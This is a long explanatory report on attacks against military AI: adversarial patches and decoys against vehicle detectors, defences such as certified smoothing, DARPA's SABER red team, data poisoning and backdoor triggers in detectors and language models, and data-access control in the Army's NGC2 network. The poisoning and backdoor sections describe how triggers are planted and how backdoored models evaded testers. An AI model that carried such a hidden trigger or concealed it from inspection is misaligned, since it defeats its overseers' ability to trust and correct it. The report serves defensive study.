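An army can hide a vehicle under a net without knowing anything about the enemy's software, and the net may also hide it from people. A bright printed panel may instead attract a person's attention. Adhikari and colleagues point out that the panel's visibility to people may not matter if software selects the images they see. If the detector misses an aircraft, the image may never reach an analyst who would have noticed the panel on its wing.

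Published comparisons disagree widely on how much optimising a pattern adds. Long and colleagues found that single-colour boards suppressed at most 5.5 per cent of detections in visible light and 10.9 per cent in infrared, against 71.5 and 75.6 per cent for their optimised board. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a random pattern on the roof, which requires no knowledge of the model, lowered average precision from 56 to 20 per cent, and an optimised one lowered it to 6 per cent.

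None of these studies tested a real camouflage net, which covers far more of a vehicle than a roof panel does. The Ukrainian drone maker who estimated that automatic targeting catches less than half of its targets blamed ordinary camouflage. If he is right, an army might gain little by adding an optimised panel to a vehicle that the detector already misses.

A decoy, by contrast, creates a false target. A dummy launcher that copies the shape of a real one can deceive both the detector and the analyst. In the earlier search of 10,000 vehicles in familiar conditions, analysts checking the detector's alarms correctly confirmed about 76 launchers and mistook about 79 other vehicles for launchers. Suppose the enemy adds 200 dummies that look as much like launchers as the real ones do. The detector flags 180 of them, and analysts confirm about 151 as launchers. The share of confirmed vehicles that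 are real launchers falls from about half to a quarter, although the detector finds real launchers as well as before.

Those dummies cost the enemy money, but the defender wastes missiles if it fires at them. An optimised panel is cheaper to make but may stop working when the defender retrains its model, while a dummy works until the defender finds another way to tell it from a real target, such as the lack of engine heat.

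### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training builds the attacker's problem into the detector's own training:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and E for the average over the training pictures. For each picture, the inner part finds the most damaging change in the allowed set. The outer part then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on that altered picture.

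This takes a lot of computation because every training step includes an attack. If the search for each damaging change takes ten rounds of calculation, training takes roughly 11 times as long. It also usually reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures, and the loss can be large. Wang and colleagues cite drops of up to 20 per cent, and one object detector whose average precision fell by 36 per cent. If the recall of a launcher detector fell from 90 to 72 per cent, it would miss 28 of every 100 launchers instead of 10, even when no enemy was trying to fool it.

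Their own attempts to add adversarial training to an existing detector were unstable and gave poor results throughout. They had fewer than 1,000 labelled pictures, a shortage armies often share. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the changes in Δ, so a model hardened against faint noise over the whole picture may still miss a car with a panel on its roof.

Wang and colleagues therefore tried a less demanding method. They blacked out everything outside the labelled boxes to make the detector learn from the cars rather than the road, and pasted random coloured patches on the cars to teach it to detect them despite a patch. Training only on blacked-out pictures caused many false alarms on ordinary backgrounds, so the team later mixed the full pictures back in. With the printed patch on the roof, this detector's average confidence was 0.75, about twice that of the ordinary retrained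 detector.

The defended detector's confidence fell to 0.62 against digital patches designed with full knowledge of the defence, and to 0.48 in the most damaging variation. It was also less confident when cars moved fast. In a test with blurred toy cars and no attack, its confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary retrained detector. An army that expects fast vehicles more often than printed patches might reasonably prefer the undefended version.

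Other defences find and remove the patch, or compress the picture to destroy fine patterns. In the same study, one patch finder located only one of two patches in a sample picture, and the detector still missed the car whose patch the finder had covered. Compression helped with random noise but barely helped with attack patches, which are smooth enough to survive it.

### A guarantee for small changes

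All these defences might fail against a cleverer attack. Certified smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. No change smaller than a certain radius can then alter that answer. In its simplest form the radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise and p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, or bell curve. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For a p of 0.9 it gives 1.28, so with a σ of 0.5 the radius is 0.64. In practice p has to be a cautious estimate from many noisy copies.

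To measure a change against this radius, one squares the change in each number that makes up the picture, adds the squares and takes the square root. If each number runs from 0 for dark to 1 for bright, a change of 0.64 spread evenly across a colour picture 256 pixels wide and high alters each number by about 0.0014, much less than the eye can see.

A painted panel is a different kind of change. A small one, 20 pixels by 16, contains 320 pixels and so 960 numbers. If the paint changes each of them by 0.5, the total size is

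0.5 × √960 ≈ 15.5

which is about 24 times the guaranteed radius. Even turning one of those numbers from 0 to 1 would exceed it. The guarantee does not imply that the panel will fool the model, only that the mathematics can no longer rule it out.

More noise would widen the radius, but to reach 15.5 at the same p, σ would have to be about 12. The picture's pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so that much noise would hide the picture, and the model could not keep giving the right label 90 per cent of the time.

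Smoothing is also slow. Wang and colleagues estimate that it needs thousands of passes through the model for each frame, which is unrealistic for live video on a small drone. In their tests, a smoothed detector's confidence fell from 0.91 to 0.46 when they placed a patch of random noise on the car, even though the patch was not an attack. ObjectSeeker, another certified defence, masks parts of the picture to counter patches, but it breaks down when there are several patches or a large one. Researchers still lack a certified defence that covers a panel of realistic size and runs fast enough for video.

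### Several sensors at once

A second kind of sensor gives the attacker another problem. Suppose a visible-light camera and a thermal camera each find 90 per cent of launchers and each mistake 5 per cent of other vehicles for launchers, and their mistakes are unrelated. The results of the search of 10,000 vehicles then depend heavily on when the army chooses to have the combined system raise an alarm.

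| Rule for an alarm | Launchers found, of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor detects a launcher | 99 | about 965 |
| Both sensors detect a launcher | 81 | about 25 |

Requiring both sensors to agree saves analysts a lot of work, but it lets an enemy hide a launcher by fooling only one of them. If either sensor can raise the alarm, the enemy has to fool both, but analysts have hundreds of extra checks to make. A sensible compromise may be to require agreement for ordinary searches and look more closely wherever the sensors disagree, since a launcher that shows up clearly in infrared but not in visible light is suspicious.

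The benefit also depends on whether fooling one sensor makes fooling the other more likely. If a board fools each camera 70 per cent of the time and the two results are unrelated, it fools both 49 per cent of the time. The board designed by Long and colleagues attacks both cameras through the same colours, so it may tend to fool them together, up to 70 per cent of the time. Radar might complement a camera better, because paint that changes colour and heat would barely affect a radar echo. An attacker would have to add reflectors, which have worked only in simulation.

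### Do laboratory attacks matter in battle?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, cautions in *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) that most demonstrations of these attacks took place in laboratory conditions, where researchers had complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings. Their results may therefore not reflect what would happen in a military operation. According to *Military researchers eye project to assess vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence (AI)*, a report in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, DARPA officials also said that they knew of no organised effort to assess fielded military AI for such weaknesses and that the operational risk was unknown.

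An attacker's knowledge of the model seems to matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues digitally tested a patch designed on YOLOv3 against a much smaller and newer detector that they had retrained for street scenes. The detector's average confidence fell only from 0.66 to 0.55, still above the usual threshold, whereas the same kind of patch had reduced a retrained YOLOv3's confidence from 0.96 to 0.36. An enemy who guesses the wrong type of model might gain very little from the patch.

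A drone also sees a vehicle more than once. If a patch hides a car in 70 per cent of frames and the frames are independent, the chance that the detector misses it in all ten frames of a ten-frame pass is 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent. Successive frames usually look alike, so the real chance is higher, but an average fall in confidence still overstates how well a vehicle can hide during a long pass. Few published figures measure whether the detector missed a vehicle for a whole flight.

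However, secrecy may protect a military model less than its owners hope. Developers often start from a public model, as Wang and colleagues assume, and an enemy can download the same one or capture a drone that carries the finished version. Printing a sheet costs little, so the enemy can try many patterns even if most fail. An army could also combine paint, nets, dummies and jamming, whereas laboratory attacks mostly use one small patch.

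The evidence that these attacks work is fairly good for low-flying drones that run lightly modified public models. It is weak for high-flying aircraft that combine several sensors and use a detector the attacker doesn't know. There is no public count of how often an optimised pattern has hidden anything in a war.

### SABER, a red team for fielded systems

DARPA's answer is a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). In March 2025 the agency asked companies for proposals to build a red team that can assess AI on the battlefield, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025). The team is to examine autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years. Its methods include physical objects such as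 patches, attacks on the models, conventional hacking and electronic warfare (jamming radio and radar signals or using false ones to deceive).

The combination makes sense because a real enemy could use a stolen model to design a panel. In its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA told a prospective bidder that a team with only hacking skills could compete, because the agency planned to combine the winners into the red team.

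The same document describes two test platforms. One is RACER, a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The other is a drone with colour and thermal cameras. Two parts of the plan address gaps in the laboratory work. DARPA told bidders that the red team would have to consider effects on several sensors, and it plans to give the team different amounts of information about the systems to see how much difference access makes.

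Federal records listed in HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* show that Lockheed Martin won a contract worth up to $4.7 million in February 2026. The same month, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that BAE Systems had received $3.9 million. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop evaluation software and take part in field tests. Kitware's work should run into 2028, and by then the military may already have deployed some of the systems that SABER was meant to examine.

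The field tests would settle more of the dispute if they included plain camouflage. A drone could fly repeatedly over the same vehicle when it is bare, under an ordinary net, under a panel of random colours and under an optimised panel. The red team could work first with no knowledge of the model, then with a similar public model, and then with the real one. The testers should count the flights in which the detector never found the vehicle, and they need many flights. Even if the detector finds the vehicle on all of 20 flights, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent.

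If the optimised panel beats the net only when the team has the real model, the military should spend more on protecting its models from theft and capture. If a similar public model is enough, secrecy will not help much, and the money would be better spent on retraining and a second kind of sensor.

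## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers in military image detectors

In an evasion attack, the enemy has to search for a pattern that happens to fool the finished detector. Data poisoning lets him choose a simple pattern in advance, such as a coloured square, and make the detector learn to respond to it. But he needs access to the training data or the model, perhaps years before he can use the pattern.

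Few published studies test such attacks on images of military vehicles. In one of them, *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO made detectors err, but only by poisoning so much of the training data that a developer would probably have noticed.

### How a detector learns a hidden trigger

Suppose an attacker wants a detector to label any tank with a yellow square on its turret as a civilian car. He takes some of the training pictures of tanks, adds the square and changes the label to "car". If r is the share of pictures he has altered, training then minimises

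(1 − r) × E[ L( f(x), y ) ] + r × E[ L( f(x + trigger), target ) ]

As before, f is the detector, L is the loss and E is an average over pictures. The first part is the error on untouched pictures. The second is the error on altered ones, for which the "correct" label is the attacker's target, "car". Real tanks almost never carry yellow squares, so the two parts hardly conflict. The model can learn to recognise tanks by their tracks and turrets, and also to label a tank "car" whenever the picture contains the square.

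A test on ordinary pictures measures only the first part, so the detector may score the same with the backdoor as without it.

Attackers can make the trigger even more specific. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports on TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. TrojAI's evaluators built models with triggers that worked only on one class of object, in one position or in one colour. To do this, they also put the trigger on other classes and left those labels correct, so the model had to learn the combination. In one picture, a patch on a zebra made the detector miss that animal, while it still found the rest of the herd. A tester who tried a tank's trigger on a truck might therefore see nothing wrong.

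### The attack on pictures of military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues collected 1,456 public pictures containing 2,438 labelled civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks. Adapting a published attack called BadDet, they blended a small colourful patch into the top left corner of 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the training pictures and changed the labels of the objects in those pictures to "military truck". They then trained two detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, and counted how often the patch made each detector mistake something else for a military truck.

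The table gives the highest success rate among nine patch sizes. F1 combines precision and recall on clean pictures as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Detector | Pictures poisoned | Highest attack success | F1 at that setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 80.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 71.5% |
| YOLOv10 | None | – | 94.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
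| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 79.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 69.1% |

The attack reached about 50 per cent success on the military pictures only when the detector's F1 score had fallen by more than 20 points, a drop that anyone testing on correctly labelled pictures would see. Patch size had no consistent effect. The attack had worked better on everyday photographs. BadDet reported 75.7 per cent success on one standard collection and 48.5 per cent on another, using YOLOv3 and a 30 per cent poisoning rate.

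The poisoned detectors also mistook many vehicles for trucks when there was no patch, often at a similar or higher rate. If a detector makes this mistake in 45 per cent of patched pictures and 43 per cent of clean ones, the patch adds only 2 percentage points. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the wrong labels caused most of these mistakes. In that case, the attack mainly made the detectors less accurate and gave the attacker little of the hidden control that makes a backdoor valuable.

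The percentages may still overstate how much an attacker needs. Thirty per cent of this small collection is fewer than 440 pictures. If the number of poisoned pictures matters more than their share, the same few hundred might also work in a collection of 100,000. They would make up less than half a per cent of it, and so few wrong labels would barely affect ordinary accuracy. The TNO experiments used only one small collection, so they cannot show whether this is true, but an experiment on language models suggests it is worth testing.

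### The 250-document experiment

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was to produce a model that wrote gibberish after the trigger phrase and wrote normally otherwise.

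One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The pattern also held when the team fine-tuned existing models, or trained them further for a particular job. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how well a given number of poisoned ones worked.

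This is good evidence that a larger training set does not by itself dilute poison, at least for simple behaviour in models of this size. Writing gibberish is much simpler than, say, omitting one army unit from a summary. The team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A second backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German, weakened as training continued on clean text. Reese and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which three of four kinds of backdoor survived later training, but the poison in that experiment made up 0.1 per cent of the text. Souly and colleagues consider the evidence on survival inconclusive.

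The figure of 250 does not carry over to detectors, which learn from labelled boxes in pictures, but researchers could run the same experiment on them. They could put the same 250 altered pictures into sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 aerial photographs and train a detector on each. They should measure how often the chosen error occurs with the trigger and subtract how often it occurs without it. If the difference shrinks as the sets grow, an army gains some protection from collecting more data. If it stays the same, a contractor who controls a few hundred pictures could be dangerous however large the collection becomes.

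### Ways into a military model

According to Liezenga and colleagues, military developers increasingly start from public images and ready-made models because building everything themselves would take too long or be impossible. Large public image collections are often spread over many web servers. Reese and colleagues describe research showing that an attacker could buy an expired web domain and replace the images stored there. Anyone who later downloaded the collection would receive the attacker's images from an address they trusted.

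*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a paper from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, cites an experiment in which researchers implanted a trigger by changing only the labels. Labelling contractors already have access to the images, and a dishonest one would not have to alter them to implant a trigger.

An army that takes and labels all its own photographs of tanks can still inherit a backdoor from the model it started with. In an early experiment with traffic signs, a backdoor persisted after the model was trained further for a new task. An attacker with access to a model's parameters can also insert a backdoor without poisoning the training data. Reese and colleagues describe a method that edits a language model's parameters directly, using 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. Its success rate is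 often close to 100 per cent.

Small drones have little computing power, so engineers often compress a model before installing it, for example by storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32. Smith and Ingram cite research in which the compression itself triggers the malicious behaviour. Testers who examine only the full-sized model would miss this, so they need to repeat their tests on the compressed version.

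Some model files carry ordinary malicious software. Files in Pickle, a common format, can run code when a computer opens them. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and Smith and Ingram note that others exploiting the same weakness were still appearing in early 2025. The detector in such a file may work perfectly, but an intruder could use the malicious code to get into the developer's computer and alter the training pictures or replace the model.

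An enemy can also stage scenes for the drones that collect training data, as in the West Point example of tanks painted with red stars. Checking the labels would not reveal this, since they would all be correct. Adding pictures of the same vehicles from other places and years is a useful safeguard, because a mark that appears on only some of the tanks is a less reliable clue for the model.

### Screening the pictures

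AutoDetect, the TNO team's own defence, checks the training data for patches before anyone trains a detector on it. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. The team trained the autoencoder on everyday photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and unusual patterns badly.

The software measures the rebuilding error at every pixel, then slides a 25-by-25-pixel window across the picture and averages the error inside it. The highest average is the picture's suspicion score. The user needs some pictures known to be clean to decide what counts as a high score. For the military collection, 99 were sufficient, and a person could check that many by hand.

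Liezenga and colleagues report the result as an AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned picture gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the military pictures, compared with 0.902 for PAD, an existing patch finder, and 0.538 for a method for spotting factory defects.

Those scores are for patches the same size as the window. On everyday photographs, the same window scored only 0.503 for patches 10 pixels wide and 0.527 for patches 15 pixels wide. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels fills 16 per cent of the window, so the ordinary pixels around it dilute its error. A smaller window raised the score for the smallest patches to only 0.632.

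In the team's attack on YOLOv10 with 30 per cent poisoning, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate, although the team doubts that such small patches would do much harm. The wrong labels may explain the result, but it is too early to dismiss small patches.

In these tests, half the pictures were poisoned. If an attacker had instead altered 100 pictures out of 10,000, and the screen caught 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest, it would flag 590 pictures, of which 95 were poisoned. People could check 590 pictures by hand, and discarding them all would do little harm unless they included most of the pictures of rare vehicles. The five poisoned pictures it missed would probably be too few to implant a trigger, although nobody has established how many it takes to implant one in a detector.

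AutoDetect relies on the poison being a visible patch that looks out of place. It would probably miss a faint change spread over the whole picture, or an unusual but real vehicle that the enemy parked in view. Liezenga and colleagues added their patches digitally and used mostly pictures taken from the ground. They have not yet shown that a detector trained on the screened pictures is free of the backdoor, which is the result a military buyer would most want.

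### Inspecting the finished model

A buyer often receives a model without its training data, and TrojAI focused on this situation. Its evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams submitted software to detect the backdoors, and two approaches stood out.

The first, weight analysis, checks a model's parameters for unusual statistics. It is fast and needs no images, but it works best when the inspector can compare many similar models, some clean and some poisoned. Its performance fell as models grew, because a backdoor changes only a small part of a large model.

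The second approach, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class the detector knows, the software searches for the smallest pattern that turns other objects into that class:

min over m and p of E[ L( f( (1 − m) × x + m × p ), target ) ] + λ × size(m)

Here p is the pattern, m marks the pixels it covers, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patterns. If 30 pixels are enough to make the model label any image a "car", while every other class takes at least 400, someone may have trained the model to respond to those 30. Reese and colleagues judge this approach more successful, especially for larger models, but it takes far more computing.

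The search assumes that the trigger is small and compact, but the evaluators also used triggers that changed the colour of the entire picture, like a photo filter. One of the research teams also showed that an attacker can train a model so that its responses to patterns close to the trigger provide little information to guide this kind of search.

False alarms were a persistent problem. A clean model may have learned a shortcut, such as treating grass as evidence of a cow, and the search can find a pattern that exploits it. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans". An enemy could exploit such a weakness whether or not a supplier planted it, so an army should fix it or restrict the model's use. The army should investigate the supplier separately, since whether the weakness was planted matters in a court or a contract dispute.

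### How well the TrojAI detectors worked

TrojAI's results varied so much between tasks that an overall detection rate would mean little. One method scored an AUROC of 0.99 on software agents that steer through a simple grid, and 0.98 on a harder version without retuning. Another method raised the AUROC from 0.6 to 0.92 on models that answer questions about pictures, where the trigger needed both a visual patch and a certain word.

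Four teams scored a perfect 1.0 on language models with fixed trigger phrases, but the test contained only 12 models. These backdoors were also fairly easy to find, because a poisoned model tended to complete its trigger phrase when given the first word. The evaluators then ran the same software on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. But in an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers typically lowered the score by less than 0.05.

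An unreliable trigger may be enough for an attacker. An army with many vehicles gains something from painting a mark on all of them even if the mark hides each vehicle in only half of a drone's passes. Future tests should include such weak backdoors and report the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, because a buyer has to accept or reject one model at a time.

### Removing a backdoor

Engineers can try to repair a poisoned model by training it further on clean pictures, to weaken the link between the trigger and the wrong answer. They can also remove the parts of the model that seem to respond only to the trigger. Both methods depend on the new pictures being clean, and both can reduce ordinary accuracy. If the inspectors raised a false alarm, the model may lose accuracy even though it had no trigger to remove.

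Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. A team that has reconstructed one trigger can check that it no longer works, but the model may contain another, and some TrojAI models had as many as four. In one experiment on language models that they cite, adversarial training sometimes backfired by teaching the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour from testers.

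For a small detector, retraining from a trusted base model may be cheaper than proving that the old one is clean. This is harder with a large language model, which may have been very expensive to train. Researchers could help by developing a way to guarantee that hidden triggers have been removed, similar to the guarantee that certified smoothing gives against small changes to an image, even if it covered only trigger patches below a certain size.

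### Signed records of data and models

Smith and Ingram recommend checksums and digital signatures. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and changing even one of the model's parameters almost certainly changes the checksum. The developer signs the checksum with a secret key, and the drone unit recalculates it before installing the model. If the two checksums match, nobody has altered the file since the developer signed it.

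The method assumes that the model was clean when the developer signed it and that the signing key is safe. A model with a backdoor from a poisoned picture would pass the check, because the developer would have signed it unknowingly. The army also needs a record of where each picture came from, who labelled it and which models were trained on it. If a contractor later proves dishonest, the team can use the record to find every affected model and retrain it without that contractor's pictures.

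These precautions take little effort compared with searching for triggers, and they also help against file tampering unrelated to machine learning. Smith and Ingram add that developers should open unfamiliar models on an isolated computer and turn on the settings that block hidden code. A 2025 US law requires a policy on model tampering, and that policy could make such steps a condition of purchase.

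### How likely such an attack is

No one has publicly confirmed a backdoor in a military model. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild", in civilian systems or elsewhere. TrojAI researchers had also run their tools on models from public collections and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems.

Attackers often have easier options than poisoning training data. Smith and Ingram argue that someone who can already break into the computers will usually find conventional hacking more practical than a mathematical attack on the model. An enemy who only wants to hide tanks may do nearly as well with camouflage nets. Poisoning also works only if the army uses the tainted data, keeps the resulting model and does not accidentally remove the trigger in later training.

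But a backdoor is designed to stay unnoticed until someone uses it, and a state that had planted one would have good reason to save it for a war. Armies might also keep a discovery secret. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026), a review from the telecoms company Orange, notes that many attacks on AI go unreported or are discovered only after deployment. It also finds the public databases patchy, including one devoted to AI vulnerabilities that displayed only ten incident reports.

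The lack of public reports of backdoored military detectors is weak evidence that none are in use if the public would rarely hear about them. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5 per cent estimate that at least one military detector in use has a backdoor. If the public would hear about it only one time in ten, the lack of reports lowers the estimate to about 4.5 per cent. If the public would hear nine times in ten, the estimate falls to about 0.5 per cent. The first assumption seems closer to the truth for secret systems with dormant triggers.

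The evidence supports spending modestly on records, signatures and data screening for every model, and paying for the expensive search for triggers only in models that help to select targets. Armies should also keep each deployed model, its training pictures and the video of any serious miss. If a detector overlooks a column of tanks with an odd mark on their turrets, investigators can paste the mark onto pictures of other tanks and see whether the detector misses those too. They can then repeat the test with a detector trained without the suspect pictures. If the second detector finds the marked tanks, the training data were probably poisoned. If it also misses them, the enemy may have fooled the first detector with the painted mark alone, without tampering with its training data.

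## The Army's Next Generation Command and Control prototype: who can see which data

A battlefield network can fail on privacy by giving correct data to the wrong person. An internal US Army memo of 5 September 2025 warned of this risk in an early version of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's new battlefield network. "We cannot control who sees what," wrote Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype. Press accounts of the memo describe weaknesses but no actual leak.

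### One pool of data for many tools

According to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), NGC2 has four layers: radios and satellite links that move data, computers in vehicles and the cloud that store and process it, a shared data layer that supplies it to applications, and the applications soldiers use. The shared layer lets an artillery program receive a drone's report of a target without anyone retyping it.

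AI tools draw on the same data. At an exercise in Colorado in autumn 2025, a recognition model marked an object in drone video as a tank, which generated an artillery mission, according to the U.S. Army press briefing *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025). The division had spent the previous week training the model on the wrecks it uses as targets there, so this success is weak evidence of how well the model would recognise intact tanks elsewhere.

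Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $99.6 million agreement in July 2025 to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others (Taylor, *Next Generation Command and Control prototype to be developed for U.S. Army*, 2025). Lockheed Martin built a parallel version for another Army division. In June 2026 the Army put Anduril in charge of a common data layer that combines Anduril's Lattice software with Palantir's Foundry (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026).

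### What the memo found

The memo's most serious finding was that any authorised user could open all the applications and data, whatever their clearance or need. The system also kept no log of what users did, according to the Reuters report *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025). If someone had copied classified files, the Army might never have found out who did it.

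The platform also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Such lists often include code that looks dangerous but is harmless, and the Army could not know which entries were harmless until someone had checked them.

Together, these faults would have let an intruder who got in through a flawed application read almost everything and leave no record. Chiulli concluded that the chance of an enemy gaining lasting, undetectable access made the system "very high risk". He also saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight, according to *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau's Breaking Defense story that revealed the memo.

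### The replies and later tests

Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot" and said normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Four weeks after the memo, Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

Palantir's statement does not answer the memo's main finding, because a platform with faultless code can still be set up to let everyone read everything. Garciga's count does not answer it either, because it covers flaws in applications. At a conference that appears to have taken place later that month, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, still described labeling data and controlling access by users' attributes as goals for the Army (GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security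 as Foundation for NGC2*). He was discussing Army data in general, so NGC2 may have been further ahead.

By August 2026 the platform had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Officials said each went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before use, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). During testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it. This suggests the Army can now monitor its software much better than it could in September 2025, although officials did not disclose whether anyone had compromised the application.

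Less is known about how well the system withstands a determined attacker. A red team attacked it with hacking and electronic warfare at the Ivy Mass exercise in May 2026, but the Army's account, *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026), gives no results. According to GAO, an Army evaluation of an exercise earlier that year left a review of system vulnerabilities to future tests.

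In July about 10,000 soldiers took part in a larger test in the Mojave Desert. Some said that applications did not show all the data they needed and that connections failed fairly often. Their commander called the system "ready, but not done" (DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026)). According to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026), the Army gave Anduril a contract in September worth up to $1.8 billion over five years. The contract begins with extending NGC2 to I Corps, which commands troops across the Indo-Pacific.

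The evidence that the Army now checks vendors' code is fairly good, though it comes from the officials responsible. None of these accounts reports a test of whether an ordinary soldier can still open records he doesn't need to see.

### How harmless records reveal a departure

Joseph Welch, the official leading NGC2, told reporters in November 2025, "It's all just Army data, and it's accessible now at every echelon." Such access could help commanders get information they need. The analyst's note about the Minab school, for example, might have reached them if it had not been in a separate tool. Pooling data also makes it easier, though, to combine records that are harmless separately but may be harmful together.

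Suppose a logistics clerk can open three unclassified tables covering four battalions.

| Battalion | Fuel deliveries | Leave roster | Vehicle repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Double the usual, by 12 March | No leave after 13 March | All due by 12 March |
| 2nd | Double the usual, by 12 March | Normal | Normal |
| 3rd | Normal | No leave after 13 March | Normal |
| 4th | Normal | Normal | All due by 12 March |

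The 2nd Battalion may be refilling its storage tanks, the 3rd may have an inspection, and the 4th's repair shop may be about to close. Only the 1st Battalion shows all three signs, so it is probably leaving around 13 March.

The chance can be estimated with the formula used earlier for a detector's precision. Say that 5 per cent of battalions leave in a given fortnight and that all of them show these signs. Among battalions that stay, 15 per cent have a jump in fuel deliveries, 20 per cent stop leave and 15 per cent hurry their repairs, for unrelated reasons. If b is the share that leave and f is the share of staying battalions that show the same signs, then

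chance of leaving = b / (b + (1 − b) × f)

| Tables the reader has seen | f | Chance that the 1st is leaving |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 per cent |
| Fuel | 0.15 | 26 per cent |
| Fuel and leave | 0.03 | 64 per cent |
| Fuel, leave and repairs | 0.0045 | 92 per cent |

Real signs are less independent than this calculation assumes, because a training exercise can cause all three at once. If another 1 per cent of the battalions that were staying put showed all three signs because of an exercise, the last figure would fall to about 78 per cent, which is still useful to an enemy planning an ambush.

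When the data was held separately, a spy would have had to request the same facts from three offices, and each request could have raised suspicion. In a pooled system, one query joins the rows by battalion and date. A user could trigger that query by accident by asking an AI tool which units will be busy over the next two weeks.

### The controls on one request

Suppose a sergeant who plans fuel for the 2nd Battalion asks to see the 1st Battalion's deliveries. To decide whether to allow this, the software needs the record to be labeled with its classification, the unit it concerns and the jobs that require it. The Department of Defense's *Zero Trust Overlays* (2024) already called for such labels, and for continuous monitoring of users, before the prototype existed. "Zero trust" means checking each request even when it comes from inside the network.

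Access by role would let every fuel planner read the whole fuel table. Access by attribute is narrower, because it compares facts about the user with the labels on the record. A simple rule might allow the request only if

clearance ≥ classification, and the job needs this table, and the user supports this unit

The sergeant meets the first two conditions but not the third, so the software denies him access. If his section later takes over the 1st Battalion's fuel, an administrator can update his access by changing one attribute.

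On a battlefield, that change may not reach a vehicle that has lost its link, so the software must decide from old information. Refusing every uncertain request could leave soldiers without data under fire. For urgent records, a better rule may be to grant access and flag the request for later review. Access controls also need to be convenient. An early version made troops type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, and commanders got vendors to replace this with a single login backed by other checks. The single login saves time, but it may also help an enemy who captures an unlocked tablet.

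Each decision should then go into a log that users cannot alter. Ivy Mass involved more than 2,500 devices. If each made 200 requests a day, the log would gain more than 500,000 entries a day, so software would have to search it for unusual patterns, such as a fuel planner opening leave rosters at night.

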